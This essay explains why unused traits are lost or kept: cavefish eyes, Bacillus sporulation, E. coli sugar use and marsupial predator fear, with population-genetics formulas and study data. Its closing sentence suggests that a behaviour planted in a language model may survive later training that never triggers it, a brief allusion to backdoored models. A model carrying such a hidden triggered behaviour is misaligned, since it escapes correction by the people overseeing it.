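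The first fish in the caves may also have changed before any new mutation spread. The Hsp90 protein helps other proteins keep their shape, which can mask the effects of inherited differences. Unusual conditions may expose those effects. Culver and colleagues discuss the suggestion that cave water, which conducts electricity less well than river water, did this to the first colonists, so that selection had variation in eye size to act on from the start. Selection would then be less limited by time than neutral decay.

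### When light returns

Cavefish still have some of what they need to make an eye. In the transplant experiments, a cavefish embryo given a healthy lens built a large eye around it. Crosses between cave populations also support this. Choy and colleagues cite earlier work in which hybrids between two populations had larger eyes as larvae than either parent population, and larger eye remnants under the skin as adults. The populations probably lost their eyes partly through mutations in different genes, so each parent supplies a working copy of some of the genes that are damaged in the other. The hybrids still grow up blind because some genes are damaged in both populations.

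In Caballo Moro, a cave in north-eastern Mexico, part of the roof has collapsed, and daylight now reaches some of the water. Eyed and blind fish both live there, the eyed fish mostly in the lit part and the blind fish mostly in the dark part. The eyed fish attack the blind ones in the light, which helps to keep them apart. Luis Espinasa and Borowsky compared DNA markers and found that the cave's eyed fish were more closely related to blind cavefish than to the eyed fish of the rivers, so they are not simply river fish that recently fell in.

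Two histories could explain this. A blind population may have regained its eyes after the roof fell in. Or surface fish may have entered and bred with the cavefish, after which selection in the lit water preserved the river versions of the eye genes while most of the other DNA came from cavefish. The second history doesn't require old mutations to reverse, because the surface fish supplied working copies of the genes. The markers could not distinguish between the two histories. Mapping the eye loci in these fish could help, because under the second history the DNA around those loci should resemble that of river fish even though the rest of the genome does not.

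## Bacteria that lost spores and diets they no longer used

Biologists disagree about cavefish largely because they are unsure of the cave populations' age, size, mutation rate and isolation. With bacteria, they can control or measure all four. They start several populations from a single strain, feed them identically, keep them apart and count the generations. Several generations pass in a day.

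This makes it easier to tell whether a trait was lost by chance or because losing it helped cells multiply. A neutral loss mutation should spread in some populations and not in others, whereas one that helps cells multiply should tend to spread in all of them. The mutation rate can be used to estimate how much loss to expect from chance alone. Bacteria also survive freezing, so researchers can thaw the ancestor, grow it in the same flask as its descendants and count which multiplies faster. They can also pick out an ancestral cell that has lost only the trait in question and measure how that loss affects its growth.

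### Six thousand generations without spores

*Bacillus subtilis* makes spores when food runs short. A starving cell divides into a large and a small compartment. The large one supplies the small one with materials and then bursts, releasing a spore that can survive heat, radiation and very long periods without food. When conditions improve, the spore germinates and grows into an ordinary cell. About 5 per cent of the genome serves this process, according to *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026).

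*Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution* (Maughan and Nicholson, 2011) describes five populations that grew for 6,000 generations in a rich liquid medium containing glucose. These conditions repress sporulation, so the cells gained nothing from being able to sporulate and used no resources to make spores. This is about as close to pure relaxed selection as an experiment can come.

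The five populations lost their ability to sporulate. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (Maughan, Masel and colleagues, 2007) analysed the loss with computer simulation and multiple regression. In a neutral simulation, non-sporulating mutants appear at a given rate and grow exactly as fast as the other cells. If simulated populations lose sporulation about as quickly as the real ones, selection isn't needed to explain the loss. Multiple regression estimates how much of an outcome is associated with each of several possible causes when they all vary at once. Neutral decay was enough to explain the loss in four of the five populations, and the paper reports evidence that selection helped in the fifth. This doesn't rule out weak selection in the other four, because a loss mutation with a very small benefit would produce almost the same pattern of loss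 as one with none.

Maughan, Birky and Nicholson (2008), in *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis*, used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and found no large deletions. The loss of sporulation must therefore have come from substitutions of single DNA letters, or from small insertions and deletions. One evolved strain no longer even began to sporulate.

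Between generations 1,000 and 2,000, cells that formed unusually small colonies also took over four of the five populations. Brown, Fishwick and colleagues sequenced one such strain, which could no longer sporulate, swim, take up DNA from its surroundings or make several nutrients, yet competed better than its ancestor. If the cell that starts such a takeover happens to be unable to sporulate, the whole population soon loses the ability. Takeovers make neutral loss sudden, but they do not make it more likely on average, because the chance that the winning cell cannot sporulate equals the share of such cells in the population at the time.

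A species can also lose different traits for different reasons. Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006), in *The Population Genetics of Phenotypic Deterioration in Experimental Populations of Bacillus subtilis*, tracked the ability to grow in minimal medium, where cells have to make nearly all their own components. Every population lost this ability in both test environments. The pattern of loss pointed to selection in one environment, but they could not determine the cause in the other.

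Bacteria grown in rich food do not always lose the ability to form spores. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports that a wild strain of *B. subtilis* kept this ability while researchers repeatedly transferred it to fresh rich medium. A single mutation in a regulatory gene changed how efficiently the strain formed spores under some conditions.

### Loss within a few dozen generations

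Sporulation can decline far faster when cells use it at the wrong time. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, grew four cultures in a medium that strongly promotes sporulation. Every 56 hours they moved a thousandth of each culture into fresh medium, so the cells alternated between plentiful food and at least 32 hours without growth. After 11 transfers, or about 110 generations, they compared the cultures with the ancestor.

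Spore production had already fallen by the fourth transfer, after roughly 40 generations, and kept falling. The evolved cultures reached 3.6 times the ancestor's peak density, but by the end of the 56 hours their density had dropped to 58 per cent of the ancestor's. Their poorer survival after the food ran out mattered little because fresh food always arrived.

Most colonies were now of a translucent type that made few spores. Sagarin and colleagues sequenced five isolates with reduced sporulation from three of the cultures. All five had mutations in the phosphorelay, the chain of proteins that controls whether a cell sporulates. Four had a mutation in the same gene, *kinA*, each at a different position, and two of those four came from the same culture. Deleting *kinA* cuts sporulation to about 9 per cent of normal. The genome has more than 4,000 genes, so neutral mutations would very rarely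 fall in the same gene in four of five isolates.

The speed also rules out neutral decay. If the mutants began as one cell in a million and made up half the culture after 110 generations, they must have had an advantage of about 13 per cent per generation. Selection was reversed rather than relaxed, because the cells still used the trait and using it put them at a disadvantage. A minority of colonies kept sporulating, and did so faster than the ancestor, though sequencing detected no mutations in them. Sagarin and colleagues attribute this change to plasticity, meaning that the same genes produced different behaviour in new conditions.

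*Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* reports a similar concentration of mutations in laboratory strains of a related species, *Bacillus atrophaeus*. Of 38 mutations, 9 fell in genes that help to control sporulation or the end of growth, although less than 5 per cent of *B. subtilis* genes have any regulatory role. The paper's explanation is that mutants which delay sporulation, or never sporulate, use up the remaining food while other cells are turning into spores.

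### What a spore costs, and what its genes cost

Karakoç and colleagues estimated how much energy sporulation takes, measured in molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Making one spore takes about 2.4 billion ATP. About 80 per cent of that is the ATP value of materials the cell could otherwise have used to grow. Turning the spore back into a growing cell takes another 6.8 billion, mostly for making proteins. The full cycle takes about 9.2 billion, roughly a tenth of the 94 billion that a cell uses in one ordinary generation at 20 °C.

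A spore can quickly save as much energy as it took to make. A cell that stays active without growing uses about 1.2 billion ATP an hour on maintenance, so sporulation uses less energy overall if the famine lasts more than 7.7 hours. If the cell can reduce its maintenance a hundredfold, that threshold rises to about 32 days. Sporulation takes 8 to 10 hours, against 30 to 60 minutes for an ordinary division, and becomes irreversible after about two hours. By then the cell has used 85 per cent of the energy needed to make the spore's RNA and proteins. When food returns on a regular schedule, cells that hold back from sporulating have a large advantage.

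In the 6,000-generation experiment, glucose kept sporulation switched off, so the cells used little energy on it, mainly to copy the unused genes at each division. Copying takes about 50 ATP per DNA letter. Relative to the cell's total energy use, deleting 1,000 letters, about the length of a gene, would give an advantage of 5 in 10 million. Karakoç and colleagues calculate that this is enough for selection to favour such deletions over neutral change in natural *Bacillus* populations, using effective sizes of 61 million and 322 million. At the smaller size, *Ns* is about 33, well above 1, the level below which drift dominates.

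But selection this weak works slowly. A deletion with that advantage would need about 67 million generations to spread, by the usual estimate of 2 ln(*N*)/*s*. Even a single deletion that removed all 211,000 letters of the sporulation genes would give an advantage of only 0.01 per cent, so its carriers would roughly double in number relative to other cells over 6,000 generations. A substitution that disables a gene without removing it saves none of the energy used to copy it. Saving energy therefore cannot explain what happened in the laboratory, although it may explain why lineages that lost sporulation long ago, such as the families that include *Staphylococcus* and *Lactobacillus*, have also lost many of the genes.

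### A hundred million generations or six thousand

Karakoç and colleagues also write that neutral decay could remove sporulation within about 100 million generations, more than 16,000 times as long as the laboratory populations took. They cite a model from *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (Masel, King and Maughan, 2007), in which the environment occasionally changes and kills every individual that lacks the trait. But in that paper's abstract, 100 million generations is the minimum average time for which a single large population keeps the trait, provided that more than 18 such changes would occur in the time the trait needs to disappear in a constant environment.

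In a constant environment, the time to loss depends mainly on 1/(*m* + *s*/2), where *m* is the rate of mutations that destroy the trait and *s* is the advantage of losing it. Population size affects this time only through its logarithm. The mutation rates that Karakoç and colleagues use can help estimate *m*. In each generation, each DNA letter in *B. subtilis* has a 3.35 in 10 billion chance of being substituted and a 1.2 in 10 billion chance of being the site of a small insertion or deletion. The roughly 200 sporulation genes together contain about 211,000 letters, so a mutation of some kind hits them about once in 10,000 cell generations.

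Many of these mutations do no harm. If one in ten destroys the ability to sporulate, *m* is about one in 100,000. Without selection, the share of cells that can still sporulate after *t* generations is e^(−*mt*), which falls to 1 per cent after about 460,000 generations. Neutral decay would take 100 million generations only if there were just 100 or so letters of DNA where a mutation would disable sporulation. The larger figure therefore does not fit a trait that depends on so many genes, in an environment where cells never need to form spores.

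In the laboratory, by contrast, the loss was too fast for mutation alone to explain. At one loss mutation per 100,000 cell generations, 94 per cent of the cells would still sporulate after 6,000 generations. For only 1 per cent to remain, the rate has to be nearly 80 times higher. The rate would be higher if mutations in many genes could stop sporulation. About 20 per cent of the genes take part in sporulation or are active during it, and damage to some of the others could stop it too. But even if every mutation in all of those genes destroyed the ability, a tenth of the cells would keep it.

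A higher mutation rate could account for the difference. Bacteria with defective DNA repair can mutate about 100 times faster than normal, and *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports mutations in DNA repair genes in the evolved strain. Such mutations do not always disable the gene, so this only suggests a higher rate. Selection favoring loss mutations would also shorten the time, but Maughan, Masel and colleagues found evidence for it in only one population.

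### Ribose, lost in every population

The antibiotic measurements described in the first section come from the best-known experiment of this kind. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is the only sugar. Every day they move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows for six to seven generations. Lenski and Travisano (1994), in *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification*, found that the populations' fitness in competition with the ancestor rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and barely changed between generations 5,000 and 10,000.

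The ancestral *E. coli* could also grow on ribose, another sugar. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001) report in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations* that all 12 populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations. To find out why, they isolated seven independent mutants that could no longer use ribose and grew each on glucose in competition with its parent. All seven were about 1 to 2 per cent fitter than their parents.

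The mutation was also unusually common, arising about five times per 100,000 cell generations. The mutants had all lost part or all of the genes for using ribose, in deletions of different lengths that began at IS150, a short piece of mobile DNA immediately in front of those genes. At the mutation rates measured in *Bacillus*, a gene of 1,000 letters acquires a mutation of any kind about once in two million generations, so the ribose deletions arose about 100 times as often.

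The high mutation rate alone would have left about 90 per cent of the cells able to use ribose after 2,000 generations. If the mutants that could not use ribose also had an advantage of 1 to 2 per cent, the users should fall below 1 per cent of the population within about 500 to 1,000 generations. That calculation leaves out interference from other beneficial mutations spreading in those early generations, some with much larger effects. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, therefore attributes the loss to three causes together. Mutants that could not use ribose arose repeatedly, they had an advantage of their own, and some also carried a more beneficial mutation and spread with it.

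*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes the same loss in a population of *E. coli* grown on glucose outside Lenski's experiment. A large deletion in the ribose genes spread to every cell. The paper also attributes the frequency of such deletions to a high mutation rate combined with a fitness advantage.

### Opposite conclusions from the same flasks

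Cooper's tests of the populations on 93 foods help show whether ribose was typical. The tests used commercial plates whose wells each contain one food and a dye that changes colour as the cells respire. On average, the evolved bacteria could use fewer foods than the ancestor, but they rarely lost the ability to use any one food completely.

He and Lenski argued that most of this decline came from antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the mutations that improved growth on glucose damaged the use of other foods. Most of the losses happened early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest, and many populations lost the same abilities. Mutation rates provided a further test. Three populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's but had adapted to glucose at a similar pace to the others, so they should have lost many more functions only if the cause was neutral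 decay. At 20,000 generations, the difference in losses was not statistically significant.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the plate tests on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000 and saw a similar decline. But the plates also showed a decline on glucose, even though the populations' competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 per cent by generation 20,000. One population had evolved the ability to live on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, and the plates did not detect that either. The evolved cells had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye on any food.

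So Leiby and Marx measured growth directly, in shaken cultures closer to the conditions of the original experiment. They compared growth with respiration in 702 combinations of strain and food. In 156 of them the cells respired without growing, and in 11 they grew without measurable respiration. Even excluding these cases, respiration explained only 18 per cent of the variation in growth rate. They had mostly chosen foods on which the plates had shown widespread losses, which should have made losses easy to find.

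At 20,000 generations, growth was better than the ancestor's in 165 cases and worse in 99. By 50,000 generations, it was better in 119 and worse in 167. The decline was concentrated in the high-mutation strains. The table gives the share of cases in which growth was worse. Some of the counts were calculated by subtracting from the published totals.

| Strains | 20,000 generations | 50,000 generations |
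|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 58 of 176 (33 per cent) | 52 of 132 (39 per cent) |
| High mutation rate | 41 of 88 (47 per cent) | 115 of 154 (75 per cent) |

Five of the seven high-mutation strains at generation 50,000 grew worse than the ancestor on almost every alternative food. The other two did not, plausibly because one had acquired its high mutation rate late and the other still uses a varied diet, living partly on material from dead cells. By the same generation, the strains with ordinary mutation rates had improved on these foods more often than they had declined. If adapting to glucose generally damaged the use of other foods, these strains should have declined as well.

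The two conclusions differ partly because respiration and growth are different measurements, and partly because 20,000 generations were too few for neutral damage to become noticeable. Cooper had found that the evolved populations often grew better than the ancestor in unfamiliar environments.

Leiby and Marx also tested whether unstable proteins could explain the losses. Most random changes to a protein make it slightly less stable, and an unstable protein works better at lower temperatures, so they grew the strains at 30 °C instead of the usual 37 °C. At generation 50,000, the high-mutation strains did better relative to the ancestor at 30 °C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases. The ordinary strains split evenly, 56 to 57. Cooling restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which a high-mutation strain had stopped growing on a food altogether. Many of these abilities had therefore not disappeared,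 because the genes still produced proteins that could work at the lower temperature. At generation 20,000, the high-mutation strains showed no such pattern, so the defect in DNA repair did not cause the temperature sensitivity by itself.

The improvements on unused foods also have several possible explanations. Some beneficial mutations affect an uptake system that glucose shares with other sugars, so selection for using glucose can preserve the ability to use those sugars too. The bacteria may also have been using some of these foods. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it consumes glucose, and the evolved bacteria excrete on average twice as much as the ancestor. The cells can feed on this acetate once the glucose is gone, and by generation 20,000 their improvement on acetate was the strongest and most general.

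### When parallel loss is evidence of selection

Cooper and Lenski treated parallel loss, the loss of the same ability in separate populations, as a sign of selection. Leiby and Marx found much less of it in the growth data. At 20,000 generations, an average of 5.3 out of 12 strains grew worse on each food, slightly fewer than the six expected by chance if gains and losses were equally likely. This average includes some foods on which nearly all strains had declined and others on which almost none had. Ribose is the clearest example of universal loss, and growth on maltose also tended to fall.

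Leiby and Marx point out that pleiotropy may still be the cause when populations do not show parallel losses. Populations may adapt to glucose through different mutations with different side effects, and the same mutation may have different side effects depending on which other mutations a strain carries. To find the cause of a particular decline, researchers have to put single mutations into the ancestor and measure what each does. The competitions with ribose mutants came close to this.

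Like the direction of the cavefish eye loci, parallel loss is strong evidence of selection only if mutation alone would rarely produce it. Without selection, each *E. coli* population would have had about a 10 per cent chance of descending from a cell that had lost ribose use by generation 2,000, and the chance for all 12 would have been less than one in a trillion. Sporulation would be lost far more easily in a *Bacillus* population whose mutation rate is 100 times the normal one, so that a loss mutation arises once in 1,000 cell generations. After 6,000 generations without selection, more than 99 per cent of the cells would have lost the ability, and the chance that five separate populations would all descend from such cells is about 99 per cent. Loss in all five *Bacillus* populations is therefore weak evidence of selection, while loss in all 12 *E. coli* populations is very strong evidence.

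### Target size, mutation rate and cost

The mutational target of a trait is the stretch of DNA in which a mutation can destroy it. Its size and the mutation rate per letter together set *u*, while cost enters through *s*, as in the earlier formulas. In a very large population, the ratio of cells without the trait to cells with it after *t* generations is

*u*/(*s* + *u*) × (e^((*s* + *u*)*t*) − 1).

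The table gives the number of generations, calculated with this formula, until only 1 per cent of cells keep the trait. The calculation uses the same assumption as above, that one mutation in ten within a gene disables it. A fitness loss of 0.01 per cent is about what a cell incurs by copying all the sporulation genes.

| Trait and rate of loss mutations (*u*) | No cost | Cost of 0.01 per cent | Cost of 1 per cent |
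|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary gene (0.00000005) | 92 million | 122,000 | 1,700 |
| Sporulation, normal mutation rate (0.00001) | 460,000 | 64,000 | 1,100 |
| Ribose use, with its unstable DNA (0.00005) | 92,000 | 38,000 | 980 |
| Sporulation, mutation rate 100 times higher (0.001) | 4,600 | 4,300 | 640 |

If keeping an unused trait doesn't reduce fitness, the time to loss is inversely proportional to the rate of loss mutations, so it varies 20,000-fold between the top and bottom rows. If keeping the trait reduces fitness by 1 per cent, the time varies less than threefold, because most of it is taken up by the spread of mutants that are already present. A trait that substantially reduces fitness therefore disappears quickly whatever its genetics, while the fate of a trait that doesn't affect fitness depends almost entirely on how often mutations damage it.

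The formula also fits the contrast between the *E. coli* strains. Suppose that using a particular food depends on three ordinary genes and that losing them neither helps nor harms the cell. After 50,000 generations, fewer than 1 per cent of cells with a normal mutation rate would have lost the ability, compared with about half of those whose rate was 100 times higher throughout. More cells would have a damaged ability than would have lost it completely, as the growth measurements suggest.

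Target size is difficult to estimate from a list of genes. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism to count the DNA letters that each food requires and glucose does not. Where growth had declined, it had not declined significantly more on foods with larger targets. Growth also held up no better on the foods that the cell uses most like glucose. Leiby and Marx suggest that some of the mutations affected regulation, which the model leaves out. The ribose genes illustrate another difficulty, since a single mobile element made them far more likely to disappear than their length would suggest.

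## Fear of predators in quolls, woylies and ground squirrels

An animal shows its fear of a predator only when it detects the predator or something like it. Without predators, the fear can be passed on without being used, like the spore genes that *Bacillus* cells copy at every division even in rich food, where they never make a spore. A fear that outlasts the predators is a vestigial behaviour. Islands and fenced reserves without predators provide many test cases. Some populations there lost their fear within 13 generations, while some ground squirrels have kept theirs for up to 300,000 years.

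### Northern quolls on Astell Island

The northern quoll, *Dasyurus hallucatus*, is a spotted, kitten-sized, carnivorous marsupial. Its numbers collapsed as poisonous cane toads spread across northern Australia. In 2003 the Northern Territory government moved 45 quolls to Astell Island, which has no toads, according to *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them* (Science News, 2018). Mainland quolls had lived alongside dingoes for about 8,000 years, but the island had no dingoes or feral cats, and the quolls there multiplied. In 2016 the biologist Christopher Jolly and his colleagues released some of the island's quolls on the mainland, but soon stopped because dingoes and cats were killing many of them.

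*The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) compared wild-caught quolls from the island and the mainland. To reach food, a quoll had to put its snout through a hole in a box, and the researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur (Yirka, 2018, *Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations*). Mainland quolls avoided the holes that smelled of predators, but island quolls, 13 generations after the move, did not.

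This comparison alone could not show that the island population had evolved, because mainland quolls might have learned to fear the scents by meeting predators, which the islanders had no chance to do. So the researchers also tested captive-born young from both groups, none of which had met a predator. The mainland young still avoided the scents, so the response does not depend on experience. The island young ignored them, and since both groups had grown up in captivity, the difference came from their parents.

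The change is most likely genetic, but a mother can also affect her young through her milk, stress hormones or behaviour. Breeding a second generation in captivity, or swapping young between mothers, would help rule out these effects. The result is still strong because the change was large. Dan Blumstein, who studies the evolution of behaviour and did not take part in the study, told Olena in *After Relocation, an Endangered Species Stops Avoiding Predator Scents* that it showed "pretty convincingly" that losing all predators for a few generations removes the ability to recognise them.

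### Why the loss was so fast

Thirteen generations are far too few for new mutations to destroy a behaviour. Suppose that damage to any one of 50 genes would remove the fear of predator scent, and that such damage arises in one in a million copies of each gene per generation. After 13 generations, only about one in 1,500 copies of the 50-gene set would carry new damage. Drift is also too slow. The population grew quickly, but even if it had stayed at 45 breeding animals, drift would have removed only about 14 per cent of its inherited variation in that time.

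However, the founders could have brought the necessary variation with them, in which case selection would not have had to wait for a mutation. They carried 90 copies of each gene. If 5 per cent of the copies on the mainland were a version that made quolls less fearful, the chance that at least one founder carried it was 99 per cent. Even for a version at 1 per cent, the chance was 60 per cent.

Selection against fear would still have had to be strong. For one gene version to rise from 5 to 95 per cent of copies in 13 generations, its ratio to the alternative must grow 361-fold, or by 57 per cent per generation. Many genes with small effects could produce the change more easily. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in fearfulness is inherited and that the most fearful 30 per cent of quolls in each generation leave no young. If the variation does not shrink, average fearfulness falls by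 about 1.9 standard deviations in 13 generations, which would make the average islander about as fearful as the least fearful 3 per cent of the founding stock. These percentages are illustrative, but ordinary inherited variation could be enough if fearful animals left fewer young.

In *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, Jolly and Phillips (2021) suggest why selection might act against fear where there are no predators. Without predators, the island's quoll population outgrew its food supply within four years. Quolls then competed mainly with one another, and those that spent less time feeding in order to stay safe got less food. On this account selection was reversed, not merely relaxed, and its direction depended on the number of predators. Jolly and Phillips present this as a hypothesis, and the graph that illustrates it contains no measurements. The hypothesis can be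 tested, because it predicts that extra food or a smaller population should slow the loss of fear even if no predator returns.

LeBas, Rodger and colleagues, in *The best of both worlds*, propose another disadvantage of fear, through pleiotropy. In a 20-year experiment, breeders selected merino sheep only for how calm or nervous they were. Calm ewes ovulated more and had more multiple pregnancies, but the lambs of nervous ewes stood up sooner after birth and moved and called more, which would help them where predators are common. Conversely, flocks that breeders had selected for twinning and lamb survival stayed closer to a threatening human and moved less than unselected sheep. Foxes and mink bred for tameness also changed their breeding seasons. LeBas and colleagues suggest that serotonin and related signals in the brain affect both fear and reproduction, so selection for more offspring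 would reduce fear even if fearful animals found as much food as calm ones.

The evidence for this link comes mostly from farmed animals. LeBas and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that bolder animals reproduced more in captivity but not in the wild. They assume that predators cancel the advantage there. They suggest testing the idea in havens by checking whether populations that lost their fear also have changes in the genes that affect these brain signals.

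Both explanations have to account for how quickly the island quolls lost their response to dingo scent, even though it did them almost no harm. A quoll that never smells a dingo never flees from one, and competition can only select against behaviour that the animal actually shows, such as hesitating at a strange object or stopping to look around. Selection could have removed the scent response quickly if it was part of a general wariness that meant the quolls got less food every night, or if the genes for it also lowered fertility. A separate scent detector, used for nothing else, should have lasted much longer.

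### Havens with one remaining predator

If fear of different predators relies on a general wariness, one remaining predator may be enough to preserve it. Blumstein called this the multipredator hypothesis. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, a study of island pitvipers, summarises the evidence from kangaroos and wallabies. Populations that lost all their predators apparently lost their defences quickly, while those that lost only one or two changed little, even in their response to the missing species. Tammar wallabies on islands with no predators, for example, stopped adjusting their watchfulness to the size of their group, and their recognition of predators weakened, but a single remaining predator was enough to maintain such behaviour.

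*What Need for Speed?* reports a similar gradation in island lizards, which sprinted fastest on islands with predatory mammals such as cats and stone martens, slower where only other kinds of predators remained, and slowest where there were no predators. Most of these islands became isolated between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago.

Even weak predation can maintain wariness if wariness reduces breeding only slightly. If wary animals leave 2 per cent fewer young because they feed less, predators must kill at least two more of every hundred unwary animals than of every hundred wary ones before they breed. In a crowded reserve where wary animals leave 20 per cent fewer young, the difference must be ten times as large. Predators also thin the population, which eases competition and so reduces the loss of young caused by wariness.

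In *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the woylie, an endangered Australian marsupial that weighs a little over a kilogram. Conservationists have attempted more than 45 woylie reintroductions, and about 70 per cent failed, probably because of predators. The study covered two regions of Western Australia, each with a fenced haven and a neighbouring population outside the fence, where foxes and feral cats live. The Perup Sanctuary, in the Upper Warren region, covers 423 hectares and has had no mammalian predators since 2010. The Dryandra sanctuary covers 1,000 hectares and has excluded foxes and cats since 2016, but it contains chuditch, native marsupial predators that weigh about as much as a woylie. A camera there recorded a chuditch chasing a woylie.

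The team measured 232 woylies in the Upper Warren (87 from the haven) and 75 in Dryandra (38 from the haven). They scored each animal's agitation at five points while a person approached the trap, caught the animal in a bag and handled it. They also counted how many mothers ejected the young from their pouches, which a frightened woylie may do to distract a predator while she escapes.

| Measurement | Upper Warren, outside | Upper Warren, haven without mammalian predators | Dryandra, outside | Dryandra, haven with chuditch |
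|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1,440 g | 1,225 g | 1,185 g | 1,120 g |
| Hind foot length | 110 mm | 107 mm | 105 mm | 105 mm |
| Agitation score | 7.45 | 5.57 | 5.10 | 5.05 |
| Mothers that ejected young | 9 of 53 | 0 of 52 | 6 of 78 | 2 of 23 |

Size matters because bigger woylies escape faster. In the Upper Warren, the haven animals were smaller and calmer than their neighbours, and none of the haven mothers ejected her young. In Dryandra, the two populations barely differed except in weight, and that gap was only 65 grams, compared with 215 in the Upper Warren. Harrison and colleagues consider this consistent with chuditch preserving the woylies' defences.

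The feeding results fit less well. The team put out stations containing seven peanuts mixed into soil, some with a piece of fox tail and fox gland secretion and the rest with cotton wool, for 408 station-nights in the Upper Warren and 180 in Dryandra. An animal that feels at risk should leave more food behind. The woylies in the Perup Sanctuary ate every peanut at every station, with or without fox scent, while those in the other three populations were more likely to finish the food where there was no fox scent. Haven animals were more likely to finish the food in both regions, and there was no evidence that the difference was smaller in Dryandra. That conflicts with the abstract, which reports no difference in behaviour between the two Dryandra populations. The statistical test was weak, though, because the Perup woylies finished everything, so the measurement could not show how much bolder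 they were. More than 700 hours of video showed no effect of havens on the time woylies spent foraging, watching or exploring.

The Dryandra populations also seem to have had weaker defences to begin with. The woylies outside the Dryandra fence live with foxes and cats, but they were less agitated than those in the predator-free Perup Sanctuary and weighed less. Harrison and colleagues suggest that predators are scarcer in Dryandra and that woylies there are less defensive as a result. If so, the similarity between the two Dryandra populations is weak evidence about the effect of chuditch.

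The havens also differ in age and size. When the study was done, Perup had been isolated for 11 years and Dryandra for seven, and food competition may be weaker in the larger haven. Age alone probably does not explain the result. An earlier study by Harrison and others found that defences at Perup declined roughly in a straight line over 12 years. If Perup's woylies started level with their neighbours and lost 1.88 points of agitation in 11 years, the same rate of decline would have produced a gap of about 1.2 points at Dryandra, but the gap there was 0.05. Still, two havens are too few to separate the effect of chuditch from other differences between the regions. The team also did not breed woylies in captivity, so the differences may come from genes, experience or both. LeBas and colleagues describe the loss of defences in havens as debated, and cite a published reply criticising the earlier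 Perup study's interpretation as premature.

Defences that persist because of one predator may also fail against another. Harrison and colleagues cite a study in which, after living with chuditch, bilbies (another Australian marsupial) coped no better with feral cats than bilbies with no experience of predators.

### Squirrels, weavers and the time to loss

California ground squirrels throw sand at rattlesnakes, can tell snake species apart and have some resistance to rattlesnake venom. Several populations have lived without dangerous snakes for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years. All of them keep the behavioural defences to some degree, though some of these defences have changed, and the squirrels still approach snake-like sticks with caution. Venom resistance, however, has almost disappeared near Lake Tahoe, where the snakes have been absent for about 70,000 years. The Arctic ground squirrel,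 a related species that has lived without snakes for about 3 million years, has neither defence. It inspects a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture and does not appear to recognise it as a predator.

Neutral decay could produce this sequence for the behaviour only if few mutations can destroy it. With one generation a year and a single gene that mutates once in a million copies per generation, damaged copies would make up about 7 per cent of the total after 70,000 years, 26 per cent after 300,000 and 95 per cent after 3 million. If damage to any of 50 such genes would remove the response, 97 per cent of gene sets would contain at least one damaged gene after only 70,000 years. A brain that recognises snakes surely depends on more than one gene. Either most of those genes have other uses, so selection removes damaged copies, or something in the squirrels' current environment still rewards the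 response.

The comparison between species is also limited because the Arctic squirrels are a single lineage, so their failure to recognise snakes may have causes other than time. The disappearance of venom resistance suggests that keeping it reduced fitness, since a physiological trait and a behaviour with the same mutational target should take about as long to disappear through neutral loss.

The village weaver, an African bird, shows a similar separation between behaviour and appearance. In Africa, cuckoos lay their eggs in weavers' nests, and a weaver can throw out a foreign egg more easily if its own eggs are distinctive and look alike. People introduced weavers to Mauritius and Hispaniola, where those cuckoos do not live. On both islands, the eggs lost much of their distinctive appearance, but the birds still reject foreign eggs. Lahti and colleagues point out that the weavers did become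 worse at detecting foreign eggs, but only because their own eggs had become harder to tell apart from foreign ones, and not because their ability to recognise eggs had decayed.

On Hispaniola this lasted at least 100 to 200 years, until a different parasitic bird, the shiny cowbird, arrived in the 1970s. Other bird species have apparently kept rejecting foreign eggs for up to 3 million years without parasites. The Arctic squirrels took about that long to lose all response to snakes, so time alone does not predict which behaviours disappear.

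### Why behaviour may outlast anatomy

Threespine sticklebacks in fresh water, where predators are usually scarcer, have lost much of their bony armour but react to predators much as their marine relatives do. Lahti and colleagues cite several more cases in which behaviour outlasted the associated body part or physiological defence, as do Rayner and colleagues, who add that the pattern "has not been subject to quantitative analysis". A fair test would need comparable measurements of both kinds of trait over the same number of generations. Behaviour is also harder to measure. A caliper can detect a 10 per cent reduction in armour, but an animal that flees 10 per cent less often still appears to have kept its response. Some of the apparent difference in how long the traits last may therefore come from how biologists measure them.

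If the difference is real, the simplest explanation is that selection barely acts on a trait that nothing triggers. A stickleback carries its armour all the time, whereas a snake response burdens a squirrel only when it meets a snake or a stick that looks like one, apart from the upkeep of the nerves involved. Later training might likewise have little effect on a behaviour planted in a language model if it never triggers that behaviour. But mutations can still damage an untriggered behaviour, so it needs protection from them to last.

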